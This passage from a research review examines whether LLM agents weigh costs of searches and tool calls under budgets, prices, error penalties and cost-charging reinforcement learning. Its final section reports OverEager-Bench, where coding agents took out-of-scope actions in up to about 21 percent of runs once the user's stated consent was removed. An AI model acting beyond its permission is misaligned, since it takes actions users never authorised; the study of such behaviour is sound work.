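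Anthropic also offers caps that do not rely on the model's cooperation. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains how to pause a session once it reaches a set cost, and says that an unattended agent has "no natural stopping point on cost". Its examples are a research task that drifts into requesting another hundred pages and a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning. These examples illustrate the worry about redundant actions well, but they do not measure how often agents behave this way.

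### Deadlines and the cost of delay

Few experiments have put agents under real deadlines, and most of those measure the quality or length of answers instead of counting optional actions. *Late but Valuable* (2026) lists several. In one, Gaia2, models set to reason harder did worse on time-sensitive tasks with a simulated clock. In another, reasoning models under time pressure sometimes stopped reasoning and answered incorrectly. A third uses a system that predicts whether an agent can meet its deadline and restricts its tools if necessary, so any fall in tool calls would result from those restrictions rather than the agent's own decisions.

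Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, ran a more direct test. Two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer with a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Every message used up time at 150 words per minute, and both copies knew this. The average message, at 93 words, therefore took about 37 seconds. One group of agents learned the limit only at the start, while the other also saw the remaining time on every turn.

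Showing agents the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4 to 32 percent. Most of the change came from agents accepting a larger share of offers, 4.5 percent instead of 0.6 percent. The average message became 6 percent shorter, but the agents exchanged slightly more messages, so the total rose from 627 to 634 words per negotiation.

The same model did far better when the limit was a number of messages. With only five allowed between the two agents, 99 percent of negotiations ended in a deal. Even the shortest deadline left time for six messages of average length, so the agents could have reached a deal in time by treating it as a limit of five or six messages. They could negotiate well enough, but they failed to work out how many messages the time allowed.

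Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether repeating the deadline would help. These reminders did not consistently help as much as showing the remaining time, which suggests that the information itself mattered. But verbal cues about urgency sometimes worked better than an exact countdown, which should not happen if agents used the countdown only to calculate what they still had time to do. Instructing agents to track the time themselves helped some models and hurt others.

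Asking an agent to work for a set time is a gentler manipulation than imposing a deadline, because nothing happens if the agent misses the requested time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work 16 times longer on the same task, Fable 5.1 took only 1.9 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and GPT-6 Astra 12.1 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended work. On one optimisation problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

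On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same at the longest and shortest requests. Most of the extra work Astra did on those tasks was therefore unnecessary for its final score, although the user had asked for it.

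## Prices on actions and penalties for errors

An agent given a price can see directly what its next action will cost, unlike an agent given only a token budget. Price experiments are therefore a fairer test of whether agents weigh optional actions. Wu and colleagues ran the price experiment that comes closest to a full dose-response test.

### A price per search from $0 to $10,000

In this experiment, each model had an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions. For each question, the model had to write a paragraph about something mentioned in real chat logs, such as a person, a place or a product code, and it decided whether to search the web first. The prompt gave the price of a search, the total budget, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version of the prompt also gave the number of searches the model could still afford, while the other left the model to work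 this out. For example, after 40 searches at $100 each, $6,000 is left, which pays for 60 more.

The full study covers GPT-5.5 and six open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The reported results of the price test mention only the open-weight models, so they provide little evidence about how stronger commercial models would respond.

When the prompt gave the number of affordable searches, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above $50. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B barely responded to the price. Nothing blocked a search that a model couldn't afford, so the models that cut back did so on their own. Their drop in searches is therefore better evidence that they weighed the cost than a drop in purchases by shoppers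 who choose at random and run out of money.

The overspending is harder to interpret because the models searched at very different rates when they saw no price message. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30 percent of the questions, or 150 times, while Gemma searched 460 times and Qwen3-30B-IT 475 times. At $50 a search, the budget pays for 200 searches, so GPT-OSS-120B could keep all its usual searches, but Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT had to give up more than half of theirs to stay within it.

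When the models had to work out how many searches they could afford, none of them kept its searching under control, and their searches no longer fell reliably as the price rose. Both versions of the prompt stated the price, and this one left out only the number of searches left, which takes one division and one subtraction to find. The models therefore seem to have responded mainly to that number. This was reasonable, because unspent money was worth nothing, but it means the price had little effect unless the prompt also gave that number. The researchers also limited replies to 512 tokens, which left a model little room to work it out.

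Price information didn't improve the models' results either. Most gained slightly less from searching when the prompt mentioned cost, and Llama and Mistral gained much less. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cost message may have distracted those two.

### Which searches the models kept

Wu and colleagues found little sign that models kept their most valuable searches as searches became scarce. When they had very few searches, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama and Mistral sometimes picked the question on which a search helped most. Their choices matched the best ones much less closely as the budget grew.

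However, the best choices are known only in hindsight, from the results of all 500 questions with and without a search. The models saw one question at a time and had to decide whether to save a search for a later question. No agent could match the hindsight choices under those conditions, so a low score partly reflects the difficulty of the task.

Searching on randomly chosen questions is a fairer comparison, and we can calculate its expected score from the study's other results. The researchers report each model's average factual score without searches, with a search on every question, and with only the model's own first searches up to a cap. If searching on every question raises the score by 0.15, searching on a random 20 percent of questions should raise it by about 0.03.

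| Model | No searches | Search on every question | Random searches on 20% (calculated) | Own searches, capped at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B chose their searches better than chance, and they were the two models that stayed closest to their budgets. The other three did about as well as chance. They searched on almost every question, so the cap kept whichever searches came first. Mistral made no searches in this comparison. These figures seem to come from runs without a price message, since models that stayed under the cap searched exactly as often as they did with no cap. The figures show that two models were somewhat selective to begin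 with, but not that a higher price made them more selective.

The models' internal activity also contained information that their choices didn't reflect. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on this activity to predict whether a model would need help with a question. With searches capped at 40 percent of questions, using the classifier to decide when to search raised Qwen3-30B-IT's score from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71. Classifiers trained to predict whether a search would help were less reliable, because a search's usefulness also depends on what it returns and how well the model uses the results.

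### Checking boxes for a prize

If an agent searches too much because it can't estimate what a search is worth, giving it that estimate should make it search less. Ding and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first.

The simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1 point. The model can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount $\gamma$. If the boxes have a 4, 68 and 28 percent chance of containing the prize and $\gamma$ is 0.2, guessing the second box immediately has an expected reward of 0.68. After one check, the reward is at most 0.2, so guessing immediately is better. In one recorded run with reasoning switched off, the model was told these chances but checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed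 the third. The two checks reduced its reward to 0.04.

The researchers ran 100 games with different chances and discounts.

| Reasoning | Told the chances | Games matching the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| On | No | 23% | 0.476 |
| Off | Yes | 20% | 0.436 |
| On | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |

The best policy earned 0.649 on average, so the model came close to it when it could reason and knew the chances. The rise from 23 to 94 percent exaggerates the improvement in its decisions, because the best policy depends on chances that the model in the 23 percent group could not know. The rise from 20 to 94 percent is more informative, because both of those groups knew the chances and only one wrote out its reasoning. Even a small model can therefore weigh an optional check against its cost when it has all the numbers and can write out its reasoning.

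### Searching at a discount

The same model did worse on factual questions, where it had to judge its own knowledge. Ding and colleagues gave it 1,000 questions in the search experiment described earlier, in which searching discounts the reward for a correct answer.

With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B searched on 97.7 percent of questions on average, and on almost all of them at every cost level, as expected if searching were a habit. With reasoning switched on, it searched on 61.4 percent of questions but adapted only weakly to the discount. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the cost but rarely included a numerical estimate of how likely the model was to know the answer. The model tended to answer if it generated a plausible candidate and search otherwise.

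The researchers then gave the model an estimate of its chance of answering each question from memory. It searched slightly more overall, on 65.3 percent of questions, but much less when searches were expensive and much more when they were cheap. Its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. A researcher who counted only total searches would have missed this change, or might have concluded that the estimates made the model less careful about cost.

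The researchers produced the estimates by asking the model how confident it was, then correcting its stated confidence using its record on other questions. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and actual success rate from 62 percentage points to 3. Most of the original gap must have been overconfidence, because the model could answer only 22.6 percent of the questions from memory.

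Overconfidence can't easily explain the extra searches, since a model that is confident in its answer has less reason to search. Even at the mildest discount, a search had an expected reward of only about 0.38, so a model that was 80 percent sure should have answered directly, but Qwen3-8B searched on most questions. This suggests its stated confidence had little influence on its decisions until the researchers corrected that confidence and put it in the prompt.

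### A routine that survived training

In the file-reading task, an agent can test any of three format features or guess them and run its code. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.67 tests and 1.42 runs per file. It always tested at least one feature before running its code, even when runs were cheaper than tests.

Ding and colleagues then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, using a reward that included the cost of tests and runs. The number of tests fell to 2.13 per file, and accuracy rose from 95.8 to 99.7 percent. But the trained agent still tested first every time, at all four relative costs, so it had not learned when to skip the first test.

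Filenames contained clues about the format, such as "tsv", which made it more likely that tabs separated the columns. The researchers trained a small program to turn these clues into probabilities and gave the probabilities to the agent. Even without further training, the agent now sometimes ran its code first, and did so less often when each run reduced the reward by more. After training with these probabilities, its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent trained without them. The advantage was statistically significant only when a run reduced the reward by no more than a test did. When a run reduced it by more, always testing first was already close to the best policy.

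The fixed routine looks like a habit, but it could also come from missing information. An agent that is unsure of the format has more reason to test it. The agent trained without the probabilities saw the same filenames and could have learned the pattern from them, but apparently didn't.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the agent probabilities that were confidently wrong. Its average reward fell to 0.203, and it ran its code 2.26 times per file, up from 1.46. The agent took these extra actions because it relied on bad estimates, but an observer who didn't know about the estimates could easily have mistaken this for a habit of running code too often.

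### Tools with price tags

In most real work, an agent has many tools to choose from, so it can respond to prices by making fewer calls or switching to cheaper tools. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this on 765 tasks that take several tool calls. Each task came with a budget of 50 credits and about 20 suitable tools, priced at random between 5 and 50 credits. In one group of runs, the agents had no cost information, while in the other they knew the budget and every tool's price, and saw how much they had spent after each call.

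| | GPT-4.1 mini, no cost information | GPT-4.1 mini, prices and spending shown | GPT-5 nano, no cost information | GPT-5 nano, prices and spending shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per task | 102.1 | 43.4 | 145.8 | 38.1 |
| Average price per call | 28.2 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Tasks within budget | 34.5% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| Tasks solved within budget | 19.1% | 30.9% | 18.1% | 48.5% |

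Spending fell by 57 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 74 percent for GPT-5 nano, although nothing stopped either agent from overspending. The number of calls per task, estimated by dividing average spending by average price, fell from roughly 3.6 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 5.2 to 1.9 for GPT-5 nano. Both agents also chose cheaper tools, but most of the saving came from fewer calls.

This is one of the largest responses to stated costs in any of these experiments, but the comparison has only two conditions, so it does not show whether the agents would respond differently to a price of 10 and a price of 40. The second group also received several things at once, and the mention of a budget alone may have led the agents to economise. Runs with all prices set to zero would help separate these effects.

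It is also unclear whether the agents dropped their least useful calls. They solved more tasks within budget, but that figure counts every overspent task as a failure, so it tends to rise when spending falls. Among the tasks that stayed within budget, the share solved fell from 55 to 46 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 73 to 55 percent for GPT-5 nano. This may be because harder tasks that would otherwise have gone over budget now stayed within it, because the agents dropped calls they needed, or both.

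GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of tasks. In one run described by Liu and colleagues, an agent had to collect four kinds of financial data about Google and spent 38 of its 50 credits on the first. It wrote that it would use the remaining 12 to fetch the balance sheet, made a call priced at 23, and then noted that it had exceeded the budget. The agent tracked its balance but didn't compare it with the price of the next call.

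The researchers built a planning system called INTENT to prevent such mistakes. Before each call, it simulates the rest of the agent's plan and estimates the total cost, allowing for retries. If a call costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $\rho$, and the agent retries until it succeeds, the expected cost is

$$\frac{c}{\rho}.$$

A call priced at 38 with a 35 percent chance of success therefore has an expected cost of about 109. If the plan looks too expensive, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the forecast. With this system, GPT-5 nano solved 76.0 percent of tasks and spent an average of 29.2 credits. When it managed its own budget, it spent more and solved fewer tasks, so it must have wasted much of that money.

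INTENT's success doesn't show that the agents had learned to weigh costs, because the system blocked calls on their behalf. When the researchers removed the forecast of future calls from the message sent after a blocked call, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell only from 63.8 to 62.7 percent. In this experiment, the forecast was much more useful for choosing which calls to block than for informing the agent.

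### Finding the cheapest route when prices change

Some tests include an instruction to minimise cost, so they measure whether an agent can economise when told to. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used travel-planning tasks with a fixed series of steps. An agent could use a separate tool for each step or combine several steps in one call. A combined call cost the total of its steps, plus or minus a small random amount. If two steps cost 18 and 22 and the combined call costs 37, combining them saves 3.

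The researchers removed the tool that would have done everything at once, which leaves 15 possible routes through a five-step task and 127 through an eight-step task. GPT-5 took the cheapest route in 95.5 percent of five-step tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7 percent, while the other eight models each did so in less than 60 percent. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5's rate fell below 75 percent.

Much of the overspending involved redundant actions. When the researchers excluded runs with repeated or extra calls, average spending above the lowest possible cost fell by 81 percent for GPT-4o, 91 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 97 percent for GPT-5, which overspent very little to begin with. Several models therefore kept making unnecessary calls even when they had a reason not to, since each call had a stated cost and the task was to keep the total low.

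Models also found the cheapest route more often when the routes differed more in cost, which shows that they used the prices. But an agent that added up the prices correctly would do just as well when the differences were small, so the models probably compared the routes only roughly.

Liu and colleagues then changed the prices partway through some tasks without telling the agents. GPT-5's rate of taking the cheapest route fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 took the cheapest route only 34.9 percent of the time. Agents were told when a tool was withdrawn, and these withdrawals harmed performance less than the price changes did, even though they changed the best route more. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be noticing the new prices. An agent that follows an outdated plan will look insensitive to cost even if it weighed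 the original prices carefully.

### Penalties for wrong answers

In their abstention experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 points and always gave 0 points for declining to answer. They tested ten models on very hard expert questions, graduate-level science questions and school maths problems.

The size of the penalty made almost no difference to how often the models declined. On the expert questions, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67 percent, but at a penalty of 10 a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent sure. Across penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5 mini's decisions agreed with this rule on only 26 percent of the expert questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement of any model, at 62 percent. Agreement was much higher at low penalties, but mainly because a model following the rule would then answer most questions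 anyway.

All ten models had negative average scores on the expert questions at high penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. Wang and colleagues also calculated the models' scores with the rule applied to their stated confidence. This would have removed 84 percent of GPT-5 mini's loss and nearly all of GPT-5 nano's, but only 40 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini's remaining loss came from answers it was wrongly confident about.

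The models didn't behave differently when the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Reasoning didn't solve the problem either. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the rule on 12 percent of questions with reasoning and 18 percent without it. Reasoning made a large difference in the box game when the prompt supplied reliable probabilities, but in this test the models had to produce a probability themselves and then act on it.

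Wang and colleagues attribute the flat line to a strong learned tendency to answer. Such a tendency fits the definition of a habit, but the models may also have ignored imaginary points. All ten models date from 2025, so later models may respond differently.

This tests whether models will forgo the assigned task, which is to answer. The models had no extra searches or checks to drop, so it doesn't test whether they would give up surplus work. A model that always answers might still skip a repeated search if each search lost it points.

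An error penalty should make useful checks more attractive. By the earlier formula for the expected score from answering, a check that raises a model's chance of being right by 0.05 adds $0.05(1+\lambda)$ points, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. That is 0.1 points at a penalty of 1 and 0.55 at a penalty of 10. An agent that weighs its actions should check more as the penalty for errors rises and less as the price of a check rises. When the error penalty is heavy, a coding agent's second run of its tests may be worthwhile.

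### Why prices changed behaviour when a token counter did not

Stated prices led several models to make fewer calls, but Ramp's live token counter had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4. The experiments used different models and tasks, so any explanation for the difference is tentative.

A priced search or tool call is a separate decision with a known cost, whereas agents use tokens all the time, including while they reason, and a token counter doesn't show how many the next action will use. An agent with 12 credits left can see that it can't afford a call priced at 23, even if it sometimes fails to check. With 12,000 tokens left, it can't make the same comparison for a search, because the search's total token use depends on how many calls come after it.

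The results of Wu and colleagues support this explanation. Most of their models cut back on searches when they saw how many were left, but the price alone was not enough. The number of searches left is also a kind of counter, but it counts the same action the model is deciding whether to take. In the earlier Budget Tracker experiments, a counter of remaining tool calls also reduced calls on customer-service tasks, without any prices.

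Stating a trade-off in money may help models respond to it, possibly because their training text contains so much about people saving money, but it seems to be neither sufficient nor necessary. Both of Wu and colleagues' prompts gave prices in dollars, and only one of them worked. The discounts in Ding and colleagues' experiments weren't money, and Qwen3-8B still adapted to them when it had good estimates.

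Agents may also lack an estimate of what an action will gain them. Supplying one made Qwen3-8B far more responsive to cost, and Ramp's controllers made the right decision every time once they knew the chance of success. Neither a token counter nor a price supplies such an estimate, so the lack of one can't explain why GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano cut their spending so sharply when they saw prices. They may have followed a simple rule, such as making fewer calls whenever a budget is tight, without comparing each call's price with its benefit.

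A single experiment could test these explanations. The same agent would receive a budget labelled in credits, dollars or tokens. In half the runs, it would see only the remaining balance, and in the other half it would also see the price of each tool in the same unit. If showing the prices reduces redundant calls under all three labels, the agent probably lacked information about the cost of its next action. If only the dollar label reduces them, the agent is probably responding to the idea of money.

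## Agents trained to pay for their actions

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers showed a cost to a trained model. Developers can also build the cost into training by lowering the reward each time the model acts. The model may then learn to skip an action without being shown a cost.

The simplest rule subtracts a fixed charge for each tool call. If $s$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $n$ is the number of calls and $c$ is the charge, the reward is

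$$R = s - cn.$$

Suppose half of the training tasks are easy, and the model succeeds on 90 percent of them with or without a search. The other half are hard, and it succeeds on 10 percent without a search and 60 percent with one. The table gives the average reward for three policies.

| Charge per search | Never search | Always search | Search only on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
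| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

When searches are free, always searching earns as much as searching selectively. At a charge of 0.3, searching only on hard tasks is best, but a model that can't tell hard tasks from easy ones does better by never searching. At 0.6, never searching is best for both kinds of model, and the success rate falls from 75 to 50 percent.

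Subtracting a charge for each search can also make a failure score higher than a success. With a charge of 0.3 per search, a success after four searches scores −0.2, while a failure with no searches scores 0. Some methods avoid this by multiplying the reward for success by a factor that shrinks with each call, so a failure always scores 0 and a success never scores less. Never searching can still be the best policy if the factor shrinks quickly enough, which in this example happens when one search multiplies the reward by less than a sixth.

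### Why the size of the charge is hard to choose

Most of these methods use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm converts the reward $R_i$ for each attempt into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

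In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that a small penalty has little effect under this calculation, while a large one suppresses calls that hard tasks need. Suppose half of the attempts succeed and each call carries a penalty of 0.01. The advantage of a success with one call is then only about 0.08 higher than that of a success with five calls, whereas the advantages of successes and failures differ by about 2.

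This argument applies only when some attempts fail. If all of them succeed, half with one call and half with five, the one-call attempts get an advantage of 1 and the five-call attempts get −1, however small the penalty is. A small penalty can therefore still remove calls on tasks the model always solves, where removing them is safest.

A large charge per call can cause training to discourage correct answers. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments, which used charges of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose the charge is 0.2, three attempts succeed with one call each, and a fourth succeeds with three calls. The first three score 0.8 and the fourth scores 0.4. The average is 0.7, so training makes the fourth attempt less likely even though its answer was right.

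Yan and colleagues compare the number of tool calls only among successful attempts, and calculate the advantage from this comparison separately from the advantage for accuracy. Their model answers questions about images and can run code or search. Compared with ordinary training, their method cut tool use from 98 to 2 percent and raised accuracy. They also selected training data to identify where tools were needed, so the reward may not explain the whole drop.

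### Paying for each search

In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer factual questions under several penalties for extra searches. Each penalty depended on how many more searches an attempt used than the correct attempt in its group with the fewest searches. If that correct attempt used no searches, an attempt that searched once lost 10 percent of the reward under a lenient penalty, taken from an earlier method called OTC, and all of it under a strict one.

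Before some runs, the researchers gave the model a warm start by training it on 1,000 questions, each answered with a random number of searches from zero to two. The table shows results on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Training | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.5% | 0 |
| Free searches, at most three | 56.3% | 3.00 |
| Lenient charge | 44.8% | 0.81 |
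| Lenient charge after a warm start | 55.4% | 1.14 |
| Strict charge | 27.0% | 0.00 |
| Strict charge after a warm start | 53.3% | 1.10 |

When searches were free, the model used all three on practically every question. The lenient charge with a warm start removed 62 percent of those searches and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so most of the searches had been unnecessary. Under the strict charge, the model stopped searching when trained without a warm start, but with one it searched and answered twice as many questions correctly. Never searching was therefore probably not the best policy at that charge, but training without a warm start got stuck on it.

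On Natural Questions, a set of simpler factual questions, the model learned a fixed routine under the lenient charge, even after a warm start. It tried to search on 99.8 percent of the questions that it had always answered correctly from memory before this training. Under the strict charge, it tried to search on 19.3 percent of those questions and on 85.4 percent of the questions it had always got wrong. Overall accuracy fell from 59.8 to 56.4 percent.

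How the penalty works may explain the routine. Once every attempt in a group searches exactly once, the correct attempt with the fewest searches has also searched once, so none of them loses any reward. Training then doesn't teach the model which searches it could skip.

### CARE-PO

Ye, Yao and colleagues (*CARE-PO*, 2026) first examined how many calls agents could do without. They recorded 221 runs by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a set of questions that require many steps of tool use. According to a separate model acting as judge, 68 percent of the calls could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

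Their training method gives each task a fixed reference budget, so the standard doesn't tighten as the model makes fewer calls. A judge model reduces a recorded successful run to its essential steps, counts them and lists the evidence they must find. For a new attempt that succeeds, the reward is

$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{n+r}{B} + m.$$

$n$ is the number of calls, $r$ is the number that repeat an earlier call, $B$ is the reference budget, and $m$ is the share of the listed evidence that the attempt never found. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a success earns between 0.5 and 1.5. A failed attempt can earn partial credit for evidence, but never more than 0.45.

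With a budget of four calls and $\gamma$ of 1.5, an attempt that succeeds, finds all the evidence and repeats no calls receives a reward of 1.32 if it makes two calls, 1.00 if it makes four, 0.55 if it makes eight and 0.50 if it makes twenty. Calls beyond the eighth therefore reduce the reward very little.

The evidence term is meant to stop the model from scoring well by doing nothing. If the budget is four and the list has two items, a call that finds one item adds a quarter to $u$ but takes a half off the evidence term. The call raises the reward even if the model already knows the answer, so CARE-PO also rewards some calls that the model doesn't need to succeed.

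Ye and colleagues also add the recorded successful run to each group of eight attempts. If most of the attempts fail without calling any tools, this run raises the group's average reward, so training makes such attempts less likely.

These measures are meant to keep training from eliminating tool use. That happened with OTC on the 27-billion-parameter model, where calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 training steps. With CARE-PO, the same model still made about three calls per attempt after 1,000 steps. Tool use didn't collapse with OTC on the two smaller models, so the evidence that CARE-PO prevents a collapse comes from one model size.

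Users of the trained model can choose low or high effort with a tag in the prompt. During training, a call near the reference budget reduced the reward 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high one. The table gives the success rate and average number of calls on GAIA's 165 questions.

| Parameters | Before this training | Trained, low effort | Trained, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
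| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

With low effort, the 9-billion-parameter model made 58.6 percent fewer calls at about the same success rate. Stating a call budget in the prompt without training did not reduce calls. The model made 8.50 calls per question, and its success rate fell to 35.4 percent.

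More than half of the saving came from runs that would otherwise have used all 20 permitted calls. Almost all of those runs had failed, so training that rewarded only success would also have discouraged them. Ye and colleagues did not compare CARE-PO with a model trained on the same tasks without a charge, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the charge. But calls still fell by 57.5 percent on the 37 questions that the model always answered correctly before and after training, so the calls it dropped there were clearly unnecessary.

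The judge labelled 21 percent of the removed calls as necessary, or about one per question. On four sets of mostly shorter questions, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both effort levels. At low effort, its success rate on one of these sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, fell from 75.8 to 63.2 percent. The recorded runs behind its training tasks had 7 to 12 calls each, so it may have learned to cut more calls than shorter questions allow.

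### Whether free calls caused the surplus

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines "tool overuse" as relying on tools for tasks a model could do from its own knowledge. If models make these calls because training doesn't penalize them, adding a penalty should eliminate them, and training without one may increase them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, ran a cleaner test of whether rewarding unused searches makes agents search less. They trained search agents with caps of one to five searches and gave a bonus for correct answers that left searches unused. They also trained a version without the bonus, keeping everything else the same. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 37.5 percent of questions correctly with the bonus and 34.8 percent without it. Its correct answers per search imply that it averaged 1.10 searches per question with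 the bonus and 1.54 without it, a reduction of 29 percent. The bonus therefore cut searches the agent didn't need.

Training without a penalty for searching can make an agent search more. In *Search-G1* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5-3B made 2.2 searches per question on Natural Questions before training and 3.3 after training that rewarded only the outcome. Its accuracy rose from 25.0 to 35.2 percent, so some of the extra searches may have helped. Gul and colleagues trained another version of the same model without a search penalty, and it settled on exactly one search per question on the same set. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't always lead to more searches, but it leaves needless routine searches uncorrected.

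These results are consistent with the explanation that surplus actions can persist when training doesn't penalize calls. They don't show whether the model was acting from habit or overestimating the benefit of a search, because training with a penalty can correct both.

### Prices the model has not seen

A model that makes fewer calls after such training may have learned to weigh each call, or it may have replaced one routine with a shorter one. For example, the agent that Ding and colleagues trained still began with a test at every relative cost.

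After CARE-PO training, the model still varied its number of calls from question to question. With low effort, the 9-billion-parameter model made about 0.22 more calls for each extra call it had made on the same question before training. But adjusting to a question's difficulty doesn't show that a model would adjust to a different charge. In many of these methods, the charge affects only the reward and never appears in the text the model reads, so changing it after training would have no effect.

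CARE-PO's effort tags come closer to stated prices, but the model saw both tags during training. The low tag also comes with an instruction that begins "Prefer fewer tool calls", so the wording could reduce calls on its own. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model made 0.76 more calls with the high tag than with the low one. The gap was 0.84 after training with the same penalty under both tags, and 1.02 after training with different penalties. Most of the gap may come from the wording rather than the difference in penalties.

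In *MeterRouter*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a router, a small network that builds a team of language models for each question and receives every model's price as a number. They set one model's price at a tenth of its normal level, its normal level and ten times that level. The router chose that model first on 92.1, 23.2 and 0 percent of questions, respectively. It switched to substitutes as the price rose, but it had seen all three prices in training and could have learned a separate response to each. It is also not a language-model agent deciding on its own actions.

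Sun and colleagues trained agents with caps of up to five searches, then tested them with caps of six to eight. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, accuracy rose from about 40 percent at a cap of five to about 42 percent at eight. The researchers conclude that the agent had learned to adjust its searching to the budget. However, the gain is only two or three questions, and accuracy doesn't measure how many searches the agent made. Raising the cap also doesn't test whether an agent would search less if each search carried a larger penalty.

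Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the price outside the agent. In *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect a learned policy to need retraining when tool prices change. They use a separate controller with cost settings that an operator can adjust. In their main test, the controller used more than twice as many tokens as an ordinary agent and gave slightly worse answers. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got better results with a small trained program that compares the cost of offering an agent more tools with the value of doing so. It reduced the number of tools offered from 7 to 4.4, with a comparable success rate. As with INTENT, neither result shows that the agent itself weighs its actions.

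None of these studies tests a trained language-model agent on a penalty for its own actions that it didn't see in training. Researchers could train an agent on tasks worth 100 points, stating in the prompt that each search loses it either 2 or 8 points, and then test it with penalties of 4 and 16. An agent that weighs the benefit of each search against the penalty should search less at 4 points than at 2, but more than at 8, and should search least at 16. It should also drop the least useful searches first. An agent that had learned one routine for 2 points and another for 8 would be more likely to use one of those routines at each new penalty.

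## Actions outside the assigned task

Most cost experiments count the searches, tool calls or tokens an agent uses within its task. Actions outside the task are rarer, so detecting a change in them takes many more runs. They can also serve different purposes, since a repeated search can at most give the agent information, while taking another team's cloud credits can let it finish a job it otherwise couldn't.

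Actions outside the assigned task raise a question of permission as well as cost. A useless search does no harm if searches are free, but deleting a user's only copy of a file without permission is wrong regardless of what the deletion costs.

### How often agents exceed their permission

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench, a benchmark of 500 harmless coding tasks. They did about 7,500 runs across four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. A program checked each run's commands and file changes against a prewritten list of out-of-scope actions.

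The rise from zero to 17.1 percent, mentioned earlier, comes from a smaller set of 76 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. The researchers ran both versions on Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
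| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

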